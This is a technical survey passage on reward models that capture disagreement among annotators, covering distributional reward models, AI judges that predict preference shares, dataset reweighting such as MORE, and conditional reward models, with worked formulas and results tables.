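A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. The simplest version, the mean-variance model, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and treats the reward as a draw from a normal distribution. A large σ should mean that people judge the response very differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on ordinary comparisons. If annotators prefer A to B, the loss is

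−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction plays the role of the margin, and a large variance in either response pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. Their second version, the categorical model, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Its loss uses the total probability that A's score exceeds B's, counting equal scores as half.

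Zhang and colleagues kept the mean and variance but made the model learn from everything the annotators had said. Their method has four steps:

1. The network predicts μ and σ for each response.
2. The difference in reward between A and B then has a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for the fact that a person who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant.
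3. Fixed cut-offs convert the difference into labels. Between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and 1.5 or more is a significant preference for A, with the same cut-offs in reverse for B. The area under the curve in each interval is the predicted share of annotators who choose that label.
4. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted shares and the actual ones.

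For example, suppose that A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and ρ is zero. The table compares two values of σ, the same for both responses:

| Predicted label | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 4% | 36% |
| A slightly better | 92% | 28% |
| Tie | 4% | 22% |
| B slightly better | 0% | 11% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 4% |

Both columns have the same difference in means. In the first, nearly everyone slightly prefers A. In the second, many people strongly prefer A and about one in seven prefer B.

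Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response that an annotator preferred. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen pair with significantly diverging preferences as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair, and guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small difference in reward as a sign of disagreement. For mean-variance models, they used |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate data, so a small difference in means and large spreads both count as signs of disagreement.

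| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean-variance, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
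| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The ordinary models were slightly worse than guessing at detecting disagreement, even when trained on every label. The new mean-variance model raised the AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615 without losing accuracy. This improvement is modest, since given one pair that people disagreed on and one that they agreed on, the model still gets them the wrong way round about 38% of the time. The best result, 0.648, came from a categorical model that needs individual ratings, which most preference datasets don't have.

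Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself. If 75% of people prefer A, four random annotators will all choose A about 32% of the time, so some "agreed" pairs would show disagreement if more people annotated them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had run a different test, using a known source of disagreement. They trained distributional models on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, on the harmless half, and on both. They calculated r², the share of the total variation in reward that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. They attribute the rest, which is the spread within the predicted distributions, to hidden context. For the mean-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpful data, 0.77 on harmless data and 0.53 on the combination. The categorical model showed the same pattern (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41). In both models, therefore, a larger share of the variation fell within the predicted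 distributions when the data mixed two standards of judgement, although nobody had labelled which half each pair came from. The exact values are hard to interpret because they depend partly on differences in mean reward between prompts, which the comparisons don't determine.

### Why comparisons can't pin down the variance

Mean-variance models can also be hard to pin down from data. Fang and colleagues show that Gaussian reward models are not identifiable from comparisons alone, meaning that different means and variances fit the same data equally well. Suppose A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The predicted preference for A is Φ(1/√2), or 76%. It stays the same if we add 5 to both means. It also stays the same if we multiply all the means and standard deviations by 10, because the factor cancels.

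The Bradley-Terry model leaves the offset of its rewards undetermined but not their scale, because it assumes a fixed amount of noise. A Gaussian model trained on plain comparisons leaves both undetermined, and if every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, both can differ from prompt to prompt. If the model predicts twice the standard deviation for medical answers as for recipes, people may disagree more about medicine, or the model's scale may just be larger there.

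Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs solve part of this. A significant preference always requires a difference of at least 1.5, which fixes the units if annotators mean the same thing by "significantly" for every prompt, a strong assumption. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited the strength labels in HelpSteer3 and cautions that they can't distinguish a larger difference in reward from one that is only larger relative to the noise. The cut-offs also apply only to differences, so they leave prompt offsets unconstrained.

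Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two "anchor" labels for individual responses. Each anchor records whether a response exceeds a fixed quality threshold, one low (τ₁) and one high (τ₂). Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that q₁ = Φ(z₁) and q₂ = Φ(z₂). Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

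The two equations determine μ and σ. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one with probability 84% and the higher one with probability 50%, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so σ is about 2 and μ is 1. Training minimises the loss on soft preference labels plus a weighted loss on the anchors.

Because the thresholds are the same for all prompts, anchors could in theory determine offsets too, much as explicit ratings do. The offsets would then depend heavily on who provides the anchor labels. Existing datasets rarely include these labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of an external reward model or AI judges, with thresholds at fixed quantiles of those scores. If the judge gives all medical answers low scores, the anchored model will learn to do the same. Each response gets its labels from a single score, so the anchors contain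 no direct information about how much people disagree.

The anchors did improve accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% with anchors from one of the AI judges, compared with 73.2% for a Gaussian model without anchors and 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved from 0.209 to 0.167. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the same anchored model scored 58.2%, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. After training on HelpSteer3, the anchored model scored higher than Bradley-Terry on both benchmarks.

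The anchors also bring in an outside judge's opinion of quality, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from a better model of disagreement. The most relevant evidence is that the predicted means and variances were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them. Fang and colleagues didn't report how well the variance identifies pairs that people disagree about, so we can't compare their method with Zhang and colleagues' 0.615 on this measure.

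*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a categorical approach, treating reward as a distribution over ordered quality levels, and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

### Distributions with more than one peak

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it represents two opposed camps of raters as one broad peak centred on a score that perhaps nobody would give. Such camps do occur; Wang and colleagues found that 24% of responses in HelpSteer2 had both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

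Their diffusion reward model, which uses a method from image generators, can produce distributions of any shape. The researchers add random noise to a response's known ratings and train a small network to predict that noise from the noisy ratings and a language model's representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores that approximate the distribution. Developers can use the mean as an ordinary reward or look at the spread.

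Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion model's predicted score distributions with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. On helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far the predicted scores would have to move to match the human ones) was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the overall distribution of ratings for every response. On correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on Wasserstein distance but slightly worse on the two other measures.

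The model also produced distributions with separate peaks more often where people disagreed. For helpfulness, 37.6% of its distributions had separate peaks when the human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% when they were at least two points apart, and 63.2% when they included both low and high ratings. But separate peaks are a noisy signal for any single response, since more than a third of the distributions had them where people nearly agreed and more than a third lacked them where people were polarised.

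A second version of the model learns from comparisons alone. Because comparisons come without ratings, Wang and colleagues gave the preferred response in each pair a target of 0.5 and the rejected one a target of −0.5. The targets in every pair therefore average zero, whatever the pair's category or quality. This should narrow differences in offset between categories, including any that reflect real quality, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this. The gap between targets is also the same for near-unanimous choices and close ones, so the model can learn about disagreement only from conflicting labels on similar pairs.

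### Judges that predict a percentage

Instead of a reward model, many developers use a language model as a judge and ask it which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges also fail to distinguish pairs people disagree on from pairs they agree on. On MultiPref, a judge given a widely used prompt picked a clear winner for 73% of the pairs annotators agreed on and 74% of the pairs they disagreed on.

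Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the percentage of people who would prefer a response. One method used ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 prompts with ten judgements each. The other used reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with a single judgement each. If the judge states a probability p that B is better, and y is 1 when the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise, the reward is

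1 − (p − y)².

A judge that estimates that 75% of people would choose B gets the highest average reward by outputting exactly 75%. With a higher number, it loses more reward in the cases where the annotator chose A than it gains in the cases where the annotator chose B. One label per prompt is therefore enough, in principle, for the judge to learn how much people disagree.

Reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning for the same number of judgements, which Li and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of prompts. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, it reduced the mean squared error of the predicted percentages to 0.076, from 0.107 for the best method that needed no training. The predictions were still typically off by about 28 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the judge's overall confidence with one number and needs much less computation, reached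 0.084 and did slightly better on the main calibration measure (an error of 0.083 against 0.088). On a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning was clearly better on both measures.

Most of the people in these experiments were simulated by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made judgements while playing randomly chosen personas. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on human data, where Gemma agreed with the majority of three annotators 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But agreement with a majority measures accuracy, so whether the percentages match real divisions of opinion remains untested.

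Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that language models struggle to predict disagreement among human annotators, and that training them to reason on problems with verifiable answers makes them worse at it. This may be because such training rewards settling on one right answer.

### Did any of these studies measure category bias?

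None of the studies compared the average rewards of two content categories with the quality of their responses, as a direct test would require. None checked whether margins in each category matched the level of agreement there, although Zhang and colleagues' data would allow a rough check. Three of the studies did measure something related.

On a benchmark called RMB, Wang and colleagues' model picked the better response in 80.8% of helpfulness pairs and 74.0% of harmlessness pairs. When it skipped the 30% of pairs it was least certain about, accuracy rose to 88.1% and 78.5%, which widened the gap between the two categories. Accuracy is not a guide to offsets, however, and did not reveal the 2.9-point offset in Ouyang and colleagues' reward model.

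Zhang and colleagues found a response tilt in AI judges, not in reward models. They looked at MultiPref pairs from red-teaming prompts where annotators disagreed and one response complied while the other refused. The judge favoured the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. It also preferred some refusals to others, and tended to reject those that simply stated an inability to help. Since people were split on these pairs, the judge's consistent preference for compliance is hard to justify by quality.

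Zhang and colleagues then used their categorical reward model to search WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, for prompts likely to divide people. Of the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. They recommend removing such prompts from benchmarks, which would keep the judge's preference for compliance from affecting the results but would not change the judge itself.

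Siththaranjan and colleagues provide the closest thing to evidence that a distributional model reduces a bias. They collected pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how accurate the model was on ordinary helpfulness pairs.

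| Reward model | Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Prefers harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard | Harmless | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Standard | Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Mean-variance | Both | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Mean-variance, risk-averse | Both | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Categorical | Both | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 66.2% | 13.4% |

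A preference for harmful answers to these prompts is an undeserved response tilt, and the risk-averse models had less of it than the standard model trained on the same data. The improvement came from a rule the researchers added afterwards, which scores each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. When judged by their mean scores, both distributional models preferred the harmful response *more* often than the standard model did. For a normal distribution, the rule subtracts about 2.3 standard deviations from the mean. It lowered the scores of harmful but helpful answers the most, because the two halves of the data moved those scores in opposite directions and so made their distributions wide.

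The same rule lowers the score of anything people disagree about, whether or not it is harmful. If the predicted standard deviation is on average 1 point larger for poems than for programs, poems will score about 2.3 points lower than programs with the same mean. This gap makes no difference when a developer compares two poems written for the same prompt. In a pool of responses to many prompts, it would be a new category bias against content that divides opinion.

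## Can one reward model learn from diverse preferences without favouring the largest source?

Developers can stop the largest dataset from dominating a reward model by changing how much each dataset counts in the loss. There is decent evidence that this improves accuracy on the smaller datasets. We can infer little about category bias from this evidence, because most of these methods add no constraint on the level of the rewards.

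### Why the largest source dominates

The Bradley-Terry loss is an average over pairs. If dataset i supplies n_i of the n pairs and has an average loss of L_i, then

L = Σ (n_i / n) · L_i,

so a dataset's weight is simply its share of the pairs. The table shows these weights for five public datasets that Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, used in their experiments. Helpful and Harmless are the two halves of HH-RLHF.

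| Dataset | Training pairs | Weight if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize (summaries) | 92,858 | 43% |
| Helpful | 43,774 | 20% |
| Harmless | 42,537 | 20% |
| OASST1 (chatbot conversations) | 18,165 | 8% |
| WebGPT (answers to questions) | 17,106 | 8% |

A given improvement on summaries lowers the total loss more than five times as much as the same improvement on WebGPT.

Difficulty matters as well as size. One pair that the network can't yet order pulls on it about as hard as four that it orders correctly with a margin of 2, so training can drift towards the source with the most left to learn. (Pairs with random labels also pull hard, but in both directions, so their effects mostly cancel.)

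*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that, in reinforcement learning environments with several tasks, a reward learned from unbalanced preference data was biased towards the majority preference. An agent trained mostly on that reward stayed safe on every task but did well only on the tasks that suited the majority.

### How MORE chooses the weights

Sources can also contradict each other. Zeng and colleagues trained separate reward models on single datasets, starting from Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. The model trained only on the Helpful dataset picked the preferred response in 66.75% of Helpful test pairs but only 35.89% of pairs from the Harmless dataset. The model trained only on Harmless scored 67.21% on Harmless and 35.67% on Helpful. Guessing would give 50%, so each model had learned something systematically wrong for the other dataset.

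Their method, MORE (multi-objective reward learning), treats the reward as a shared part plus a drift from each source:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + Σ λ_i · d_i(x, y).

Here r* reflects what people value across all the sources, d_i is the drift specific to source i, and the weights λ_i determine how much of each drift ends up in the reward. The aim is to find weights that make the drifts cancel. Nobody can observe the drifts directly, so MORE works with gradients, which give the direction in which each source's loss changes fastest. Each training step has four parts:

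1. Draw a batch that contains pairs from every source.
2. For each source, calculate the gradient g_i of its loss. To save computation, MORE does this only for the network's final layer, which turns features into a score. The first version also averages each gradient with those from earlier steps, to make it less noisy.
3. Find the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, that is, minimise ‖Σ λ_i g_i‖², where no weight is negative and they sum to 1.
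4. Update the whole network using the reweighted loss, Σ λ_i L_i.

Suppose the final layer has only two parameters. One sets the reward for detailed instructions and the other the reward for clear writing. Call the negative of a source's gradient its pull, because training moves the parameters in that direction. Let Helpful's pull be (4, 1) and Harmless's be (−1, 1), so the sources disagree about detailed instructions and agree about clear writing. With two sources, the best weight for the first is

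λ₁ = g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

cut off at 0 and 1. Here this is 5/25, or 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for Harmless. The last two columns of the table show how much a small step lowers each source's loss, relative to the size of the step.

| Weights (Helpful, Harmless) | Combined pull | Improvement on Helpful | Improvement on Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 (Helpful is four times larger) | (3, 1) | 13 | −2 |
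| 0.5, 0.5 (equal sizes) | (1.5, 1) | 7 | −0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8 (MORE) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Even when the two datasets are the same size, simply mixing them makes the model worse on Harmless, because Helpful's gradient is larger. MORE weights the two gradients so that their conflicting parts cancel, leaving the part that lowers the loss on both. In general, a small enough descent step along the shortest combined gradient doesn't raise any source's loss. But MORE calculates its weights from the final layer alone, so this guarantee doesn't extend to the rest of the network.

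The drawback is slower learning on Helpful, where the improvement falls from 7 to 1. MORE also gives the most weight to sources with short gradients, which are often the ones the network has already learned. With pulls of (4, 0) and (1, 0), which point in the same direction, MORE would put all the weight on the second. With pulls of (4, 0) and (−1, 0), the combined pull would be zero, so the final layer would learn nothing from that batch.

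A more basic weakness of a shared reward is that it keeps any bias common to all the sources. If annotators in all five datasets overvalue long answers, MORE keeps that preference.

### What MORE changed

In the first version of the experiments, from 2023, simply mixing all five datasets gave 52.63% accuracy on Harmless, barely better than guessing. MORE raised it to 61.85%. Dataset size can't explain the difference, because Zeng and colleagues had cut every dataset to 17,106 pairs to match the smallest.

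A more likely explanation is that Harmless was outnumbered. The reward models trained on the other four datasets all shifted the margins on Harmless test pairs in a similar direction, while the one trained on Harmless shifted them in a different direction. Four small sources that agree can act like one large source. Consistent with this, when Zeng and colleagues mixed only Helpful and Harmless, in nearly equal amounts, plain mixing scored 63.45% on Harmless and MORE scored 63.14%. Even with all five datasets, the simpler method of training on them one after another, with Harmless last, roughly matched MORE.

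MORE was also less well calibrated than plain mixing in the two-dataset test. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, was 0.051, compared with 0.032 for plain mixing. The models trained on only one of the two datasets had errors of about 0.3. On a mixture of WebGPT and OASST1, the errors were 0.130 for MORE and 0.101 for plain mixing. Zeng and colleagues suggest that two sources provide too little diversity for the method.

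The final version of the paper used larger models, a lower learning rate and about 40,000 pairs per dataset, with small datasets resampled to reach that number.

| Base model | Harmless accuracy, mixing | Harmless accuracy, MORE | Average accuracy, mixing | Average accuracy, MORE | Calibration error, mixing | Calibration error, MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6% | 64.6% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 0.054 | 0.036 |
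| Pythia-2.8B | 66.7% | 66.3% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.9% | 73.2% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.056 | 0.050 |

The nine-point gain on Harmless has disappeared, even for the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. It seems to have depended on the details of the original training setup. Calibration is still better at every size, though the advantage is smallest for the largest model.

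Larger networks also handle mixed data better. At 7 billion parameters, a model trained on a plain mix of the datasets averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for five specialist models, each tested only on its own dataset. A large enough network can presumably infer from the text which standard applies.

Zeng and colleagues argue that better calibration leads to better chatbots. They used each reward model to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, fine-tuned a chatbot on the chosen responses, and asked GPT-4 to compare the chatbots. GPT-4 preferred the chatbots trained with MORE in 44% to 45% of comparisons and the others in 32% to 34%.

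Calibration can't be the cause, however, because doubling every reward would change the calibration error a great deal without changing which of the four responses wins. MORE may have moved the chatbot towards helpfulness and somewhat away from harmlessness, which could be part of the explanation. With the 7-billion-parameter reward models, the MORE chatbot was better than the other chatbot at predicting Helpful test data (a perplexity of 12.0 against 16.9, where lower is better) but worse at predicting Harmless test data (10.0 against 8.7). The same was true at the two smaller sizes.

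The paper also reports that MORE reduces extreme margins, which it calls "over-rewarding". Most of this reduction comes from mixing the data. For the 1.4-billion-parameter models, the unusually large correct margins on Helpful averaged 0.87 after training on Helpful alone, 0.63 after plain mixing and 0.60 with MORE.

This evidence covers accuracy and the spread of rewards within each source, but not prompt offsets, which cancel out of every L_i and so out of any weighted sum of the L_i. Zeng and colleagues didn't check whether equally good responses from different sources received equal rewards.

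### Giving each domain a fixed share

A more recent method gives each domain a fixed share of the loss instead of searching for ideal weights. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models on 74,000 preference pairs about mathematics, code and safety. Generative reward models are language models that write a critique of two responses and then name the better one.

Su and colleagues first measured how much the domains interfere with each other. A reward model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone scored 96.4% on the mathematics pairs in RewardBench. Adding code to the training data reduced this to 94.0%, and adding safety as well reduced it to 92.6%. Accuracy on safety rose from 68.0% to 82.2% once the safety data was included. They explain the interference with the same calculation as in the worked example, where a step that helps one domain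 harms another when their gradients point in opposing directions.

To remedy this, they first train a specialist for each domain, so that no other domain can interfere. A single "student" model then writes critiques for pairs from all three domains, and the specialist for each pair's domain gives feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word). The feedback is positive if the specialist would be more likely than the student to write that token, and negative if it would be less likely.

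This creates a new version of the size problem, because critiques differ in length. Mathematics accounted for 63% of the tokens that the student wrote, code for 22% and safety for 15%, and an average over tokens would weight the domains accordingly. Su and colleagues instead average the loss within each domain and combine the averages using target shares that they set in advance. They then tested the student with and without this step on twelve sets of test pairs:

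| Domain | Share of tokens | Accuracy, weighted by tokens | Accuracy, fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63% | 86.1% | 86.0% |
| Code | 22% | 70.4% | 73.9% |
| Safety | 15% | 76.1% | 78.6% |

This is the most direct evidence that the largest source crowds out the others and that reweighting helps. The two smaller domains gained about 2.5 and 3.5 points, and the largest lost almost nothing. Reweighting is also simpler than MORE's fix, although developers have to decide what share each domain deserves.

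Su and colleagues' results differ from Zeng and colleagues' finding that a 7-billion-parameter model can absorb mixed data without much loss. Su and colleagues' models were the same size, but their mixed training rewarded only the final verdict, which gives the network much less information about why a judgement was wrong. Their domains also require different skills, such as checking a proof or spotting a bug, and are only loosely connected to differences between people. A model that only names the better of two responses doesn't assign a reward level, so the experiment provides no evidence about offsets.

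### Asking for wider margins where people agree

The term m that Padmakumar and colleagues subtract from the margin changes what the loss demands of each pair. If k of n synthetic judgements favour the first response, then

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2).

For example, a vote of eight to two gives m = 0.6. The ten judgements per pair came from Llama 3 70B, an open language model, sampled with some randomness to imitate a varied group of people.

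The researchers tested the resulting reward model on 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets, two of which were not in the training data. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged the three estimates. The table shows the correlation between the reward model's outputs and these averages, which are *predicted* preferences.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | With the term m |
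|---|---|---|
| Prompts with several valid answers (106) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Prompts with one correct answer (44) | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Datasets used in training (100) | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| New datasets (50) | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The improvement is, as hoped, on prompts that allow different answers. But it is small for a test of this size, since a correlation of 0.6 measured on 106 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06. The difference between the models is somewhat more reliable than that because both were tested on the same pairs. Results for individual datasets ranged from a gain of 0.186 on one of the new ones to a loss of 0.040 on WebGPT. On prompts with several valid answers, the predicted share of people was still off by an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 26 before.

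The comparison also isn't quite like for like. Padmakumar and colleagues downloaded a popular model to use as the ordinary reward model. They trained their own version on the same data but chose its learning rate from several candidates. Some of the gain may come from these choices.

Does the extra term do what it's meant to? Suppose a share p of people prefer response A, the data contains everyone's choices, and m correctly reflects the split. If Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the average loss is

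−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m).

The table shows the value of Δ that minimises it.

| Share who prefer A | m | Ideal Δ without m | Ideal Δ with m | Implied share with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.39 | 1.81 | 86% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.91 | 95% |

The term m widens the gap between two responses' scores most where people agree. It doesn't shrink the gap where they disagree, because m is then near zero and the pair gets roughly the ordinary loss. The gap for a contested pair is therefore smaller only relative to the gaps for other pairs. If the ordinary loss would have produced the right probabilities, adding m makes the model overconfident.

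A worse problem arises when the synthetic judgements contradict the human one. The formula uses an absolute value, so m measures how strongly the votes lean but not which way. If all ten synthetic judges prefer the response that the human annotator rejected, m is 1, and the loss requires a wider margin in favour of the human's choice, even though that choice may well be a mistake or a minority view. When the reward gap is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has a magnitude of 0.73 for such a pair, compared with 0.5 without the margin. Using the share of votes as a soft label would avoid this, because the share also shows which response the judges preferred.

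The term also changes how much each source counts. Unanimous pairs start with almost 50% more influence than evenly divided ones, so a dataset of questions with clear answers gains influence relative to a dataset of creative writing. Padmakumar and colleagues did not measure bias in reward levels.

### Telling the reward model which standard applies

With reweighting, a single scoring rule still has to satisfy every source. Another option is to tell the reward model which rule to use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give an example of why this could help. The best length for a story is greater than the best length for a summary, so a reward model that does not account for the type of task would have to use one length for both.

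InternLM2, an open language model from 2024, was trained with a conditional reward model of this kind. Its developers put a different system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) in front of the data from each domain, such as dialogue, poetry, coding or mathematics. One network learned from up to 2.4 million preference pairs. During reinforcement learning, the developers added the matching system prompt to each response before scoring it, but these prompts were not given to the chatbot.

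They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter reward model without the system prompts. Accuracy was higher with them on all six test sets:

| Test set | Without system prompts | With system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (first batch) | 73.3% | 75.1% |
| Helpful (later batch) | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Harmless | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Reddit replies | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Mathematics | 72.1% | 77.2% |

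The gain was smallest on Harmless, even though the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was a main reason for the design. Perhaps a red-teaming prompt makes it clear which standard applies, whereas a summary could be judged in several ways.

System prompts could make category bias worse. A network can attach a bonus to a system prompt as easily as to a type of question, and the bonus would cancel out of every comparison within the domain. However, InternLM2's reward model had a second feature that does act on the level of rewards. Its developers added a penalty of

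−log(r + 5) − log(5 − r)

for each reward r, with a weight of 0.02. The penalty is lowest at r = 0 and rises steeply near −5 and 5, which keeps all scores inside that range.

A pair of responses with rewards of 3 and 2 has the same margin as a pair with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, so the comparison loss is the same for both, but the penalty is smaller for the second. The difference is only about 0.01 after weighting, but the comparison loss doesn't counteract it, so over a long training run the penalty should bring the average rewards of different domains closer together. This would happen whether or not their responses were equally good, which is also the objection to equalising rewards in general. The developers wanted stable scores across training runs, and they compared the two reward models only on accuracy.

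### What conditioning needs from the data

Conditioning works only if the data includes examples of each standard applied to a range of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that such examples are often missing when people write their own prompts and then judge the responses. Medical experts, for instance, ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. If only experts ask about rare diseases, the data can't show what anyone else would want to read about them, and telling the reward model who is asking doesn't provide that information. The user's expertise is a confounder because it affects both the question and the preference.

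HH-RLHF has an extreme version of this problem, because workers judged harm only in red-teaming conversations. A reward model conditioned on "harmless" therefore gets no training examples of that standard applied to a recipe. Using one fixed system prompt per domain creates the same limitation. Developers could avoid it by having people judge the same pairs by several standards.

Newer reward models accept written standards instead of a fixed list. *RewardAnything* (2025) takes a plain-language principle along with the prompt and candidate responses, and scores each response by how well it follows that principle. The quality of the principle matters a lot. In a preliminary experiment, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that language models judged responses barely better with principles they had written themselves, but significantly better with a filtered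 set.

Conventional reward models could in theory do something similar if users state their preferences in the prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well this works. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in style, such as in how formal, concise or technical they were. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made that response the most suitable of the four. For example, a request to define armed robbery became a request for a precise legal definition in one case and for an explanation for teenagers in another.

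This design reveals response tilt because each of the four responses is the right choice for one of the prompts. A reward model that always favours the same style would therefore pick the right response 25% of the time and get 50% of pairwise comparisons right. The best of 24 reward models picked correctly 49% of the time, and the best pairwise accuracy was 70%. Current reward models respond to stated preferences, but a general preference for certain styles still often overrides them. The model with the best pairwise accuracy did better on chat and safety (73% each) than on writing (68%) and reasoning (66%). These figures compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't measure offsets. The preferences are also synthetic, although Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the tasks by hand.

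### Rewards-in-Context changes only the policy

Rewards-in-Context also uses conditioning, but it conditions the chatbot rather than the reward model. Yang and colleagues do not train the reward models that supply the scores for its prompts, so the method does not correct any category bias in those models.

The training has two stages. In the first, the policy learns from an existing dataset with the reward scores added. Few responses in that dataset score well on every reward, so in the second stage the policy generates more responses. Yang and colleagues prompt it for the maximum score on all rewards but one, score the new responses with the same reward models, and fine-tune it on the better ones.

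When the chatbot is in use, a formula converts the user's weights into target scores. With N rewards, any reward whose weight w is at least 1/N gets its maximum as the target. A smaller weight gets a target that is a fraction N · w of the way from the minimum to the maximum. For example, if a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, the targets are the highest helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 40% of the way up the range. One model can serve many users this way, with about a tenth of the computation that a reinforcement learning baseline needed.

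The method leaves offsets uncorrected and then compares scores across prompts, which makes the offsets matter. In the second stage, Yang and colleagues discard any response that falls below a threshold on every reward, and they set each threshold for the whole dataset, for instance at the 70th percentile. If both reward models give low scores to everything about medication, good answers about medication will be among the first discarded. The target scores have a similar problem, because the same score can mean an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. Yang and colleagues didn't test for either effect.

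*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) replaces the scores with a record of which response in a pair wins on each quality. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An offset shared by both responses doesn't change which one wins, so the method avoids the problem with absolute scores. But existing reward models still determine the winner on each quality, so any bias they have towards certain kinds of response can pass into the training data.

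## How can separate preference profiles be learned?

Developers can tell a reward model which standard applies only if they know the standards in advance. If they don't, they can try to infer preference profiles from people's choices. This is much easier when the dataset records who made each choice, but many datasets don't.

### What a single model loses

Suppose 70% of users belong to group 1 and 30% to group 2. Both groups like clear recipes. On medication questions, group 1 prefers a direct answer and group 2 prefers advice to see a doctor. Everyone follows their group's preference 90% of the time.

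| | Cooking: clear recipe over vague one | Medication: direct answer over referral |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group 1 who prefer the first | 90% | 90% |
| Share of group 2 who prefer the first | 90% | 10% |
| Share of everyone | 90% | 66% |
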